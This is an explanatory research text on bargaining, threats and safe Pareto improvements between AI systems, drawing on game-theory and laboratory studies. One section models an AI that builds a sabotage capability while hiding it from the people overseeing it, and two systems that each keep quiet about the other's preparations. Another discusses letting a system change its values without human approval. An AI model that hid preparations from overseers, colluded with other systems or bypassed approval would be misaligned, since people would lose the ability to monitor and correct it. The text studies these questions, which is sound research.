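Oesterheld later identified a gap in the case for his own proposal, and the Center on Long-Term Risk restates this gap in its agenda. An SPI is a new way of bargaining that beats the default, but it doesn't necessarily beat every alternative to the default, so B may have no reason to choose it over one of those.

In the sabotage example, suppose B's default is to concede half the time, which gives it −1 on average if A makes the threat. A surrogate goal is safe compared with this default and raises B's average to 2.5. But if A would learn of B's policy before committing, B could do better by never conceding, which would give it 4.

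One response, taken by DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to look for a change that improves on any strategy. If B thinks never paying is best, it can make that its original program and add renegotiation. B then has no default to defend, though it must hold the beliefs their theorem assumes.

Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into two steps. B first decides whether to adopt the surrogate, holding its other choices fixed, and only then whether to make further commitments such as refusal. Baumann recommends the same order because, if a threatener punishes B for committing to refuse, the surrogate will already be in place to absorb the punishment.

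Yudkowsky raised a related objection that the surrogate goal may not be stable. A successor that fears platinum spheres has the same reason to protect itself that B had, so it might adopt a second surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, or delete its fear of spheres. Baumann replies that B could make the successor want to keep its goals, though he isn't sure how best to do this without also blocking changes that B would later welcome.

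### How early commitments can shut the option out

These proposals work only if a party is still free to adopt them when they are needed. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without being pushed to, but worries that earlier systems or their developers could accidentally remove the option.

In a commitment race, an AI that hurries to lock in an unconditional demand for 60 per cent may leave its successor no room to renegotiate. It could instead promise to withdraw the demand if the other side has made an incompatible one. But the other side might then make a high demand to trigger the withdrawal, so the AI might prefer the unconditional demand.

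A sensible safety rule could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult people. This exception would need care, since a misaligned system might describe some other change to its values as a surrogate goal.

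Waiting is also risky. If surrogate goals work only when adopted before all other bargaining commitments, a system that delays adopting them may lose the option. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore warns that efforts to stop hasty commitments could also delay the ones that make SPIs possible. It plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and to write a checklist of risk factors for developers.

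## Does building threats pay once its costs are counted?

In the sabotage example, the systems spent nothing to gain the ability to sabotage. Suppose instead that each must spend 1 unit on it before the talks, perhaps as computing time used to find flaws in the other's defences. They then divide the 10 units using Nash's rule. The table shows what each has left after subtracting what it spent.

| | B doesn't buy the ability | B buys it |
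|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't buy the ability** | (6, 4) | (4, 5) |
| **A buys it** | (8, 1) | (5, 3) |

Before the cost, the ability is worth 3 units to A if B lacks it and 2 if B has it. For B, it is worth 2 if A lacks it and 3 if A has it. Each system therefore gains by building it, whatever the other does, and they end up at (5, 3) instead of (6, 4). Their threats offset each other in the division, so the only thing they get for the cost is a much worse fallback if they fail to agree.

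If only A can buy the ability, buying it raises A's payoff from 6 to 8 and lowers B's from 4 to 1.

The waste is greatest at a price just under 2, where A and B both still buy the ability and together lose almost 4 of the 10 units. Between 2 and 3, A wants the ability only if B lacks it, while B wants it only if A has it, so each has to choose unpredictably. At a price of 2.5, for example, each buys it half the time. Above 3, neither buys it.

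The incentive to build threats is stronger if a party can keep inventing worse ones. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a threat that B would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under Nash's rule, this threat earns A $500, so A gains by inventing it if doing so costs less than that. If both sides spend $400 on such a threat, the threats cancel out and each side is $400 poorer. Every further dollar of possible harm earns the threatening party 50 cents under Nash's rule, however large the threat already is, so a party gains by looking for worse threats as long as each dollar of research adds more than $2 of harm.

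### Guns and production

Most preparations for conflict can be larger or smaller, and they use up resources that could have produced something. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models both features. In the model, two parties dispute some land. Each has a fixed stock of labour, turns part of it into guns, and uses the rest to produce goods on whatever land it gets. The parties can make a binding deal about the land but not about the guns.

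If they fight, the winner takes all the disputed land. Guns determine who is likely to win, through what economists call a contest function. A common one makes A's chance of winning

g₁/(g₁ + g₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the two sides' guns. War destroys nothing in this model, but the parties still prefer a deal because each extra unit of land adds less to production than the one before.

The parties know in advance which rule they will use to divide the land. Write U for a party's fallback, which is its expected production after a war, and V for its production under the deal. W is its ideal payoff, the most it could get while leaving the other side no worse off than in a war. Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules:

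- *Split the surplus* gives both parties the same gain over the fallback: V₁ − U₁ = V₂ − U₂.
- *Equal sacrifice*, like the ROSE point, leaves both parties equally far below their ideals: W₁ − V₁ = W₂ − V₂.
- *Kalai–Smorodinsky* gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain: (V₁ − U₁)/(W₁ − U₁) = (V₂ − U₂)/(W₂ − U₂).

If the parties start with the same land and labour, they provably make the most guns under the split-the-surplus bargaining rule, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the disputed land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much labour the parties waste on guns. Both parties are therefore best off under equal sacrifice.

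Suppose, for example, that A and B dispute 200 units of computing capacity and each has 100 units of labour. A system's output is the square root of its capacity times its remaining labour. The table gives the equilibrium under each rule, with Nash's rule and war for comparison.

| How they settle the dispute | Labour each spends on guns | Output of each |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, with a reliable ban on guns | 0 | 100 |
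| Equal sacrifice | 27 | 86 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 81 |
| Nash's rule | 35 | 80 |
| Split the surplus | 45 | 74 |
| War | 50 | 50 on average |

Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their proof because it was hard to compare with the other rules. In their simulations, it behaved much like the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, as it does here.

### Why equal sacrifice leads to fewer guns

Building one more gun reduces its owner's output by the same amount under every rule, but how much extra land the owner gets depends on the rule. Under the split-the-surplus rule, the gun raises the owner's fallback and lowers the other side's, and both changes directly affect the division. The lost output shrinks the surplus, but both sides share that loss, while only the owner gets a larger claim.

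Under equal sacrifice, fallbacks matter only through the ideal payoffs. The labour that goes into a gun lowers its owner's ideal payoff, which counts against the owner in the division. The gun also lowers the other side's ideal payoff, because the owner would now hold out for more land in any deal. But this effect is weak, because a party at its ideal already has a lot of land, so losing a little matters less. In the example, a small rise in A's chance of winning lowers B's ideal payoff only 58 per cent as much as it lowers B's fallback.

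The proof covers only identical parties. Anbarci and colleagues tested unequal parties numerically and found that equal sacrifice was still best for both if the parties were fairly similar or the disputed land was important enough. If the parties were very different, sometimes no rule was best for both, because changing the rule also moves land from one party to the other. Neither of the other two rules was ever best for both.

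The result also depends on the Pareto frontier being curved. If the frontier is straight, the usual symmetric rules coincide, as Skaperdas points out, so switching from Nash's rule to equal sacrifice would normally save no resources.

### Norms against threats

Even on a straight frontier, the parties can reduce arming by giving guns less weight. Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, consider rules under which A's share of the stake is

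b × g₁/(g₁ + g₂) + (1 − b) × ½.

The weight b measures how much guns affect the division of the stake. In equilibrium, each side spends b/4 of the stake on guns. If the stake is 100 units and war would destroy 40 of them, b is 0.6 under Nash's rule, so each side spends 15 units on guns and has 35 left from its half. If the parties divide the stake purely by their odds of winning, b is 1, and each spends 25 and keeps 25. If they ignore guns, b is 0 and each keeps 50.

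Garfinkel and colleagues interpret a low b as a strong norm against threats. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that such norms explain why diplomats denounce threats while their own countries arm. The denunciations could sustain a norm that saves both sides money, even though they may look hypocritical. Anbarci and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the model against data.

A norm of ignoring guns may not be stable. If B has no guns, A can buy one, start a war and take everything the war leaves. If war destroys 40 per cent of the stake, A gets 60 units, more than the 50 it gets by keeping the peace. Ignoring guns is therefore stable only if war destroys at least half the stake. Otherwise, the rule must give guns enough weight that each side keeps some for defence. If war destroys 40 per cent, a weight of 0.02 is enough, and each side spends about half a unit on guns. If war destroys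 only 10 per cent, the weight must be at least 0.4, and each side spends 10 units, which is still less than half of what it would spend under Nash's rule.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) examines a game in which two parties start with 100 units each and divide whatever they don't spend on guns, with guns alone deciding who gets what. In equilibrium, each spends 50 and ends up with 50. The worst an opponent can do is spend everything on guns, which leaves less to win. If both parties prepared for that, each would spend only 41 and end up with 59. Each side therefore arms too much because it ignores how its own guns shrink the other's share, not because it is too fearful.

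### When the parties gain from trade

A and B may have more to lose than the disputed resource. In *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018), two countries make different goods from the resource they divide, and each needs both goods to produce efficiently. They can trade after a peaceful settlement but not after a war. The more their goods differ, the more they gain from trade.

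If the gains from trade are large enough, a country would rather have half the resource and a trading partner than the whole resource and no trade. Its ideal deal then leaves the other country a substantial share, however few guns that country has. Guns therefore no longer affect the ideal payoffs, so neither country makes any under equal sacrifice.

The next table shows the borderline case, in which half the resource with trade is worth exactly as much as all of it without trade. Each country starts with 100 units, and the figures follow from Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formulas.

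| Rule | Guns made by each | Payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sacrifice | 0 | 200 |
| Split the surplus | 0 or 33 | 200 or 133 |
| Nash's rule | 20 | 160 |
| War | 50 | 50 on average |

The split-the-surplus rule has two equilibria here. In one, neither country has guns and neither gains by making some. In the other, both arm because each expects the other to. Nash's rule leads to some arming however large the gains from trade are. If the gains are small, all three rules lead to some arming, and the equal-sacrifice rule again leads to the least.

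In this model countries always arm less for a settlement than for a war. By contrast, in the model in Chang and Luo's *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (2017), where the damage from war depends on the parties' own choices, parties always arm more to protect a settlement than to fight, and they prefer to fight if war does little damage. Skaperdas's version of the weighted rule allows both results. The parties arm more for a settlement whenever b is larger than the fraction of the stake that would survive a war.

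The cost of arming can become a reason for war if the parties meet repeatedly. A settlement may require both sides to pay for guns in every period, while a decisive war would end the need for them. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that their argument against war may therefore fail over several periods if the parties can't commit to future divisions.

### Why neither side can fix the rule alone

In the sabotage example, each system would gain 1 unit if both used a rule that ignored the ability to sabotage. But if only A stops buying that ability, its payoff falls from 5 to 4. If A also insists on 6, and B has the ability and demands the 6 that Nash's rule gives it, their demands total 12 and they get the fallback. The systems would have to agree on the new rule before buying the ability, and each would have to trust the other to follow it later.

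A system with an advantage in threats may also prefer Nash's rule to the new one. If only A can buy the ability to sabotage, it gets 8 under Nash's rule and 6 under the new rule. B could compensate A for switching, which would save the 1 unit that A would otherwise use to arm. If they split that saving evenly, B transfers 2.5 units to A and the result is (8.5, 1.5). B makes this transfer to stop A from arming, so A has in effect replaced a threat to sabotage with a threat to arm.

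In *Benevolent Mediation*, Canidio and Esteban find a similar problem when parties expect a mediator to favour the stronger side. The parties may spend resources on becoming stronger before mediation begins, which moves the waste to an earlier stage. Canidio and Esteban suggest that the mediator could prevent this by first having the parties compete in making visible concessions to each other that require giving up something of value.

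Another remedy is to put part of the stake beyond dispute, as courts do within a country. In the model by Garfinkel and colleagues, arming falls in proportion to the amount that remains in dispute. But each side counts only its own savings when deciding how much to spend on this protection. With a weight of 0.6, securing another 10 units of the stake would save each side 1.5 units of guns. If this cost 2 units, it would be worthwhile for the pair, which would save 3 units in total, but neither side would fund it alone.

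### Whether the other side can see the preparations

Economists developed these models for states, firms and people in lawsuits, and applying them to AI systems is conjecture. The models of guns above assume that A and B can observe each other's preparations, but AI systems may not be able to.

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2022) shows that a better fallback may earn a party nothing if the other party can't observe it. The paper considers two parties that know a deal is better than no deal but don't know each other's fallbacks. If a party could get more by reporting a better fallback, one with a poor fallback would make the same report, and the only way to discourage this is to let some talks fail. So if the talks always succeed, the expected result can't depend on the fallbacks. When the frontier of possible deals is a straight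 line, this holds even if each party's fallback is a clue to the other's, provided the clue never rules out any possibility.

A secret ability to sabotage would therefore benefit A only if talks sometimes broke down. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point about deterrence. Hidden arming can't be part of a stable peace, because if nobody expected a war, each side would secretly spend its arms budget on something else.

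In one model, each side secretly decides whether to pay for arms that make it strong. Direct talks make war less likely for any given level of arms, but this makes arming safer, so more parties arm. If the cost of arming is moderate, the overall chance of war rises. Some mediators can avoid this by hearing each side in private and sometimes keeping a strong side from learning that its opponent is weak, so that the strong side accepts less. This reduces the reward for pretending to be strong, and therefore the reward for becoming strong.

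If the same logic applies to AI systems, safe Pareto improvements could encourage arming by making a failed bargain less harmful. This is a further conjecture, because Meirowitz and colleagues did not study safe Pareto improvements.

Making arms visible wouldn't guarantee peace either. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, model countries that choose their armaments before deciding whether to fight. If the cost of war is neither very low nor very high, every equilibrium includes some chance of war in each period.

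### Whether a contract could ban arming

A ban on arming would restore the (6, 4) division if A and B could enforce it. When the other side complies, cheating gains A 2 units and B 1 unit, after subtracting what each spends on arming. A fine of slightly more than 2 would therefore deter both if inspectors caught every cheater. If they caught only one in four, the fine would have to be more than 8.

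Inspection has risks too. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control between states is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* extends this warning to agreements on AI. The problem might be severe for A and B, because B might need to search A's code to check that A has no tools for sabotage, and could find flaws there that would let it sabotage A.

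A ban might also be hard to define. A system that looks for flaws in its own software to repair them may learn how to attack similar software. It could then gain the ability to sabotage with almost no extra resources. In the sabotage example, using fewer resources to build that ability would reduce the waste, but a failed bargain would still leave the systems with −2 and −4. Where the parties choose how many guns to buy, a lower price might not save money. Under the weighted rule, if guns cost half as much, each side buys twice as many and spends the same amount.

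### Moving first

In the sabotage example, A gains nothing by arming first if B has time to respond, because B gets 3 if it also buys the ability and only 1 if it doesn't. A gains only if it can reach a deal before B responds, or use its lead to keep B from ever catching up. *When the world's at stake* notes that some arms control agreements depend partly on both sides accepting that they are equally vulnerable, and that a race for a lasting AI monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

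A large enough lead can make the stronger side prefer war to bargaining. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models parties that invest before a dispute and spend more if they fight. Suppose the stake is 100 and A's efforts are three times as effective as B's. With one plausible choice for the model's other numbers, both sides invest 9.4 when they expect to bargain, and A gets 75, for a net gain of 65.6. If they expect to fight, B invests only 0.9 because it will probably lose. A invests 8.1, spends another 9 on fighting and wins 90 per cent of the time, for an average net gain of 72.9. A therefore does better by committing to a fight, while B's net gain falls from 15.6 to 0.1. If the two are equally strong, both do much better by bargaining.

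Whether the parties fight also depends on the bargaining procedure. If the weaker side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gets everything the parties save by not fighting, and the stronger side then nearly always prefers war. Schaller and Skaperdas conclude that keeping the parties evenly matched makes peace more likely. If this carries over to AI systems, people might reduce the risk of conflict by limiting how much stronger one system can become than another. However, the model doesn't cover systems whose strength keeps changing.

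### Whether preparations would alert people

None of these models includes an outsider that might punish a party for arming. People could shut down a system, or restrict its access to computers, if they caught it preparing to sabotage another. Suppose only A can acquire the ability to sabotage, and being shut down would leave it with 0. A gets 6 if it doesn't arm and 8 if it arms unnoticed, so arming raises its expected payoff only if the chance of discovery is below 25 per cent.

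To gain from its threat, A has to show B that it can carry out the threat while hiding this ability from people. B would lose 3 units if A armed unnoticed by people, so B would have a good reason to report A. But if both systems had already armed, each might keep quiet because an investigation could expose its own preparations too. How often this would happen is unknown and would depend on how closely people monitored the systems.

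## Does similar reasoning let AI systems rule threats out?

When each system must give up 1 unit to gain the ability to sabotage, A and B both do so and end up with (5, 3) instead of (6, 4), and neither gains by holding back alone. But suppose both systems run on the same model and reason in the same way. If A decides to hold back, B has probably reached the same decision by the same steps. A is then in effect choosing between (6, 4) and (5, 3), so it holds back.

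This reasoning works under evidential decision theory. An agent following that theory judges each action by how well things would probably go if it took that action, including what the action indicates about other agents' choices. The reasoning fails under causal decision theory, because A's choice has no effect on B's.

Holding back can be the better choice even if the two systems don't always choose alike. Let p be the probability that B makes the same choice as A, whichever choice A makes. A expects 6p + 4(1 − p) from holding back and 5p + 8(1 − p) from arming, so it should hold back if p is above 80 per cent. The threshold for B is the same. If gaining the ability to sabotage took no resources, matching choices would give (6, 4) whether both systems armed or neither did. The systems would then have a reason to hold back only if talks sometimes fail.

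### Cooperation without contact

The most developed version of this idea concerns agents that can't communicate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) considers agents so far apart in a very large universe that they can never affect one another. Some of them probably reason alike but have different goals. If one of these agents advances the others' goals where this takes few resources, that is evidence that the others are doing the same for it, and all of them can gain. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

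Nobody negotiates in such a case, but the agents still face a bargaining problem. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Neither sees the other's choice, and each thinks that cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If the plan is for Bob to send x dollars, Alice expects to gain x/2 − 1 and Bob expects to gain 2.5 − x, so both expect to benefit if x is between $2 and $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents. However, Alice can infer little about Bob's choice from her own unless both have the same plan in mind.

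The systems could instead all maximise a weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. Treutlein shows that weights that look neutral can leave a party worse off than if nobody had compromised. In one example, two parties get (0, 0) if each pursues its own goals. Scaling their payoffs to have equal variance and maximising the sum leads to (−1, 3), so the first party has no reason to take part. To avoid this, the parties need a fallback that specifies what each would get without the compromise. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be a natural rule to agree on, since agents looking for a simple and principled rule are likely to find it.

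Finnveden also works out how much correlation a deal needs. If at least one side can adjust how much it helps, a deal that benefits both exists when

c₁ × c₂ × b₁ × b₂ > 1.

Here c₁ and c₂ are how much each party thinks its cooperation raises the other's chance of cooperating, and b₁ and b₂ are how much each can benefit the other per unit it gives up. For Alice and Bob, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25.

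In a very large world, each agent also influences many distant agents that share its goals, and their sacrifices count as a cost to those goals. The product is therefore divided by each side's influence on agents that share its goals. If agents have an influence of 0.1 on those with different goals and 0.2 on those with the same goals, and the benefits are 6 and 1, the result is 1.5 and a deal is possible. If the influence on agents with different goals were only 0.05, the result would be 0.375 and there would be no deal.

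DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. This is a problem for A and B too, because their goals differ, which is why they are bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published some of the main work on evidential cooperation but, according to its *Overview* of the subject, does not currently treat it as a research priority.

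### What correlated reasoning permits

Treutlein uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of a dependency equilibrium to ask which outcomes agents that reason this way could reach. In a dependency equilibrium, each party does what is best for itself given what its own choice indicates about the others' choices, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium it treats the others' choices as fixed.

More exactly, the parties share a belief about how their actions are correlated. Any action that a party might take under this belief must have at least as high an expected payoff as every alternative. Each expected payoff takes into account what the others would probably do if the party took that action. If the belief gives an action zero probability, it doesn't determine what the others would do if the party took it. The definition therefore gives such actions a tiny probability and lets it shrink to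 zero. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium if each party believes that the other would defect if it defected.

Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that a great many outcomes qualify. Suppose each party believes that the others will do their part in a given outcome if it does its own, and will otherwise take specified backup actions. Doing its part is then best for each party, as long as the outcome gives it at least as much as its best reply to the others' backup actions would.

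Deals struck from either of the main fallbacks pass this test:

- *An equilibrium fallback.* The backup actions are the equilibrium itself. The best reply to them gives each party its fallback payoff, and the deal is better than that.
- *Nash's threat point.* The backup actions are the threats. If A had a reply to B's threat that beat the deal, A could have used that reply as its own threat and struck a better deal from there. The original threat would then not have been A's best one.

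The second result holds even when the threats leave a party worse off than an ordinary equilibrium would, as in the earlier bargain where A got 2.5 instead of 3.

If side payments count as part of each system's action in the sabotage example, then (6, 4) and (9, 1) are both dependency equilibria when only A can sabotage. When both can sabotage, every division of the 10 units from (0, 10) to (13, −3) is a dependency equilibrium. At (13, −3), B pays A 7 units because it believes A would otherwise sabotage it.

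A doesn't have to announce a threat or commit to one here, because B's belief has the same effect as commitment in Nash's model. The definition also doesn't require that A would want to carry out the sabotage, because it tests only actions the parties might actually take. The credibility objection therefore applies to these equilibria too.

B could just as well believe that if it refuses to give in, a system that reasons like it won't make threats. Correlated reasoning is consistent with either belief and gives no reason to prefer one. Treutlein considers assuming a shared belief too restrictive unless something such as repeated contact or mutual simulation produces one. A's commitments about how to respond to B may also affect what A can infer about B, so the parties could end up in a commitment race over what to believe.

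### Doubts about both fallbacks

Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in evidential cooperation, because of the credibility objection and because rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. Distant agents also make no explicit threats, although Treutlein allows that threats might matter for the same reason that bargaining does. The doubts about credibility and explicit threats are weaker for A and B, which can communicate and may be able to prove that they have made binding commitments. The case against threats between them therefore rests mainly on the claim that rational agents would refuse to give in.

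The equilibrium fallback seems more natural for agents that can't affect one another, but it has a problem when there are three or more parties. The table gives an example from Treutlein, with the parties renamed A, B and C.

| What the parties do | Payoffs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| Each pursues its own goals | (5, 5, 15) |
| A and B compromise with each other | (8, 8, 5) |
| All three compromise | (6, 6, 17) |

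C happens to benefit when A and B pursue their separate goals, so it loses 10 units when they compromise. The three-way deal is better for everyone than the equilibrium in the first row, but A and B would leave it to get 8 each. C won't accept less than its fallback of 15. The three together require 31 units but can produce at most 29, so no deal would satisfy them all, even with side payments.

In this example, A and B have a better option that C's fallback doesn't account for, and they aren't threatening C. Treutlein calls this a strong argument against the equilibrium fallback and suggests another. In it, each party assumes that the others may form whatever groups and efficient deals are worst for it, but won't do harm merely to apply pressure. Treutlein proves that if each party's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the parties, this fallback guarantees a stable deal, which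 no group would do better by leaving.

But Nash's rule doesn't necessarily choose a stable deal. In this example, it gives (7, 7, 11) from the new fallback of (5, 5, 5), and A and B would still leave to get 8 each. Treutlein's suggestion that this fallback would lead to a stable bargaining solution is wrong here.

Finnveden describes a similar case in which two parties cooperate at a third's expense. Each of the two can reason that if it works with the other and ignores the third, the other will probably do the same. By the same logic, A and B might stop threatening each other and still threaten C together.

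### When only one system can do harm

Suppose A and B run identical programs, but only A has found a way to sabotage the other. The program threatens anyone who would give in, and gives in whenever refusing would be worse. A therefore threatens B, B gives in, and the result is (9, 1). A's choice is evidence that B would have made the same threat in A's position, but this doesn't hurt A because B can't threaten A.

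The similarity helps A predict how B will respond. If A would refuse the demand in B's position, B will probably refuse too, and the threat would leave A with 5 instead of 6. So similar reasoning deters A only if that reasoning already favours refusal, as an updateless agent's might.

Finnveden's condition gives A little other reason to give up its threat. If the threat is free, A loses 3 units by giving it up and B gains 3, and B can compensate A only by losing a unit for each unit A gains. The product in the condition therefore can't exceed 1, the threshold for a deal, however similar the two systems are. If A must spend 1 unit to be able to sabotage, it loses only 2 by giving that ability up. A deal then becomes possible if each system raises the other's chance of cooperating by more than about 82 percentage points, though B would again be compensating A for not arming.

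### Choosing a rule before knowing one's role

A and B might still reject threats if they chose a rule before knowing which of them could make threats. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, to ask what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post about evidential cooperation, then called MSR, gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. Before they know which of them will be hungrier, they could agree that the hungrier one will get more. An updateless brother would follow this agreement after learning who was hungrier, even if they had never made it.

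For A and B, the argument depends on how much threats waste. Suppose exactly one of them will be able to acquire a means of sabotage, and compare Nash's rule with a ban on threats that gives (6, 4).

| Cost of the ability | A prefers the ban if its chance of being the one is | B prefers the ban if A's chance is |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Below 40% | Above 40% |
| 1 unit | Below 50% | Above 25% |

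If the ability uses up no units and every threat succeeds, threats only move units from one system to the other, so there are no odds at which both want the ban. If the ability uses up 1 unit, both want the ban when A's chance is between 25 and 50 per cent. This range would also widen if threats were sometimes carried out, because carrying them out wastes much more.

The obvious objection is that A already knows it is the one that can do harm. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) makes this point about a king who knows he is king and wants to keep oppressing people. It imagines a hundred men ranked by strength, each able to overpower anyone weaker, and a god who enforces any agreement they sign. The strongest man won't sign a ban on oppression because nobody can oppress him. The second strongest then gains nothing by signing, since the only man who could oppress him isn't bound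 by the ban. The same argument applies to each man down to the second weakest. The post looks for a way for similar reasoning to rescue the agreement but doesn't find one.

An updateless A would ignore that it turned out to be the stronger system, but it isn't clear how much else it should ignore. The CLR post doubts that there is a true original position, because even someone who has thought little about the matter will have a rough idea of whether they stand to gain. If A adopts the veil of ignorance because it expects to benefit, it can't infer that a system with worse prospects will adopt it too. Small differences like this can break the correlation the argument depends on.

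The problem is worse if the veil hides goals as well as roles. A may have known its goals for as long as it could reason. A and B must also decide how much a gain for one goal is worth compared with a gain for the other, and they can't read this off their payoff scales unless the scales share a common unit.

Real uncertainty about strength can partly substitute for a veil of ignorance. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* suggests a variant in which strength affects only the odds of winning a fight, so that a man's chance of winning is his strength divided by the sum of his and his opponent's. If strength equals rank, the strongest man would still lose about 31 per cent of his fights against random opponents. He would therefore support a general ban on any harm that hurts the loser more than about 2.25 times as much as it benefits the winner, as would every weaker man. Two AI systems are in a similar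 position while neither can tell which of them will find the next flaw in the other's defences, but that uncertainty ends once one of them finds it.

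## How people and current AI models respond to fallbacks and threats

Experimenters can check Nash's rule with real money. Each extra £1 in a party's own fallback should add 50p to its share, and each extra £1 in the other party's fallback should take 50p away. The sizes of these two effects, in pounds, add up to 1. If people ignored fallbacks, the sum would be 0.

### How far fallbacks move the deals people make

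In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had pairs of people divide a sum of money. Each person's fallback was drawn at random and known to both. In one version, both people made a single demand at the same time, as in the last two steps of Nash's 1953 model. In the other, they could exchange offers freely. People responded to changes in the fallbacks only about half as much as Nash's rule predicts, in late rounds as well as early ones. A simple model in which people care about each other's earnings could explain this weak response, though dislike of risk couldn't.

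Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, put the combined effect in that experiment at roughly 0.4 with single demands and 0.6 with free offers. If A and B divide 100 units and have fallbacks of 45 and 5, Nash's rule gives them 70 and 30. If they started from an even split and moved only 0.4 or 0.6 of the way to that division, they would end up at 58 and 42, or 62 and 38. In other experiments the paper reviews, the response was between 45 and 88 per cent of the predicted size.

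The 2017 paper also reports a new experiment with 176 people at the University of Aberdeen. Each pair had £10 to divide. Beforehand, each person spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers and added 15p to their own fallback for every string they finished. One person in each pair got shorter strings, so the fallbacks usually differed. In about a quarter of the 440 bargains, one person earned a fallback of more than £5 and would have lost money by splitting the £10 evenly. The table gives the combined effect, which should be 1 under Nash's rule.

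| | Single demands | Free offers for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither fallback above £5** | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| **One fallback above £5** | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Only the last figure is statistically compatible with Nash's prediction. Much of the shortfall comes from bargainers' tendency to split evenly. When neither fallback was above £5, 54 per cent of agreements with single demands and 42 per cent of those with free offers were exactly even. When one fallback was above £5, these figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent.

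This suggests threats might move deals between people less than Nash's model implies. People abandoned the even split mainly when one of them could do better by walking away. A threat can't normally create that situation, because it lowers the other side's fallback and often the threatener's own. In the sabotage example, A's commitment to sabotage lowers its own fallback from 6 of the 10 units to 5, so an even split no longer leaves A worse off than failure. But nobody in these experiments deliberately lowered another person's fallback, and no fallback was below zero. People might concede more to someone who could really hurt them, or they might refuse out of anger.

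Pairs in the Aberdeen experiment often failed to agree, even though both people knew the fallbacks and a deal could always leave both better off. The failure rate was 38 per cent with single demands and 20 per cent with free offers. When both systems in the sabotage example have committed to threats, a breakdown leaves them with 16 fewer units in total than it would without sabotage. If they also failed 20 per cent of the time, the threats would waste 3.2 of their 10 units on average, though they might take more care to agree when failure was that bad.

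### Whether people carry out costly threats

The credibility objection holds that a threat shouldn't count if the threatener would rather not carry it out. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) tested this with a game in which the first person can either share or grab. Sharing gives the first person $7 and the second $13. If the first person grabs, the second can accept $3 and leave the first with $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. Punishing costs the second person $3, so if they care only about money they will always accept, and the first person should grab.

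In some sessions, the second person could first send the other a message in their own words. The message was not binding, and in standard theory it should have made no difference. But threats changed what people expected and deterred grabbing. They also made people more likely to punish those who grabbed anyway.

Dufwenberg and colleagues attribute this to anger at getting less than expected. A person who has made a threat and expects it to work is counting on $13. If the other person grabs, the most the threatener can get is $3, which is $10 less than expected. In their model, the wish to hurt the other person grows in proportion to this shortfall. Punishing means giving up $3 to take away $17, so the threatener will do it if each dollar the other person loses is worth at least about 18 cents to them. Someone who expected only $3 from the start isn't disappointed and accepts. Making a threat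 can therefore make it credible, because it raises the threatener's own expectations.

*Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011) studied a longer contest of 15 rounds. In each round, one person demanded money from another and could punish them if they refused. If both cared only about money, the extorter would never punish and the target would never pay. But most targets paid, and extorters punished more often and more severely as they gained experience. This pattern fits a simple kind of spite, in which the extorter values the target's losses. Bolle and colleagues also identify a type of target that declines every demand, which resembles the policy of never paying.

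The credibility objection may rule out fewer threats between people than it seems to, because anger or spite can make someone want to punish the other side even at their own expense. It is unclear whether this applies to AI systems, which, as Clifton noted, lack visible anger. A system that didn't act on frustration would need another way to make its threats credible. Both experiments also gave one side the power to punish without charging for it, so they don't show whether people would pay for that power in advance.

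### How language models bargain

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on language models. One benchmark of negotiation scenarios, *PieArena* (2026), defines each party's walk-away payoff as the most it could get outside the current talks, and counts any deal worth less than that as irrational. Because this payoff is fixed before the talks start, the benchmark can test whether a model uses its own fallback but not whether it would try to damage the other side's.

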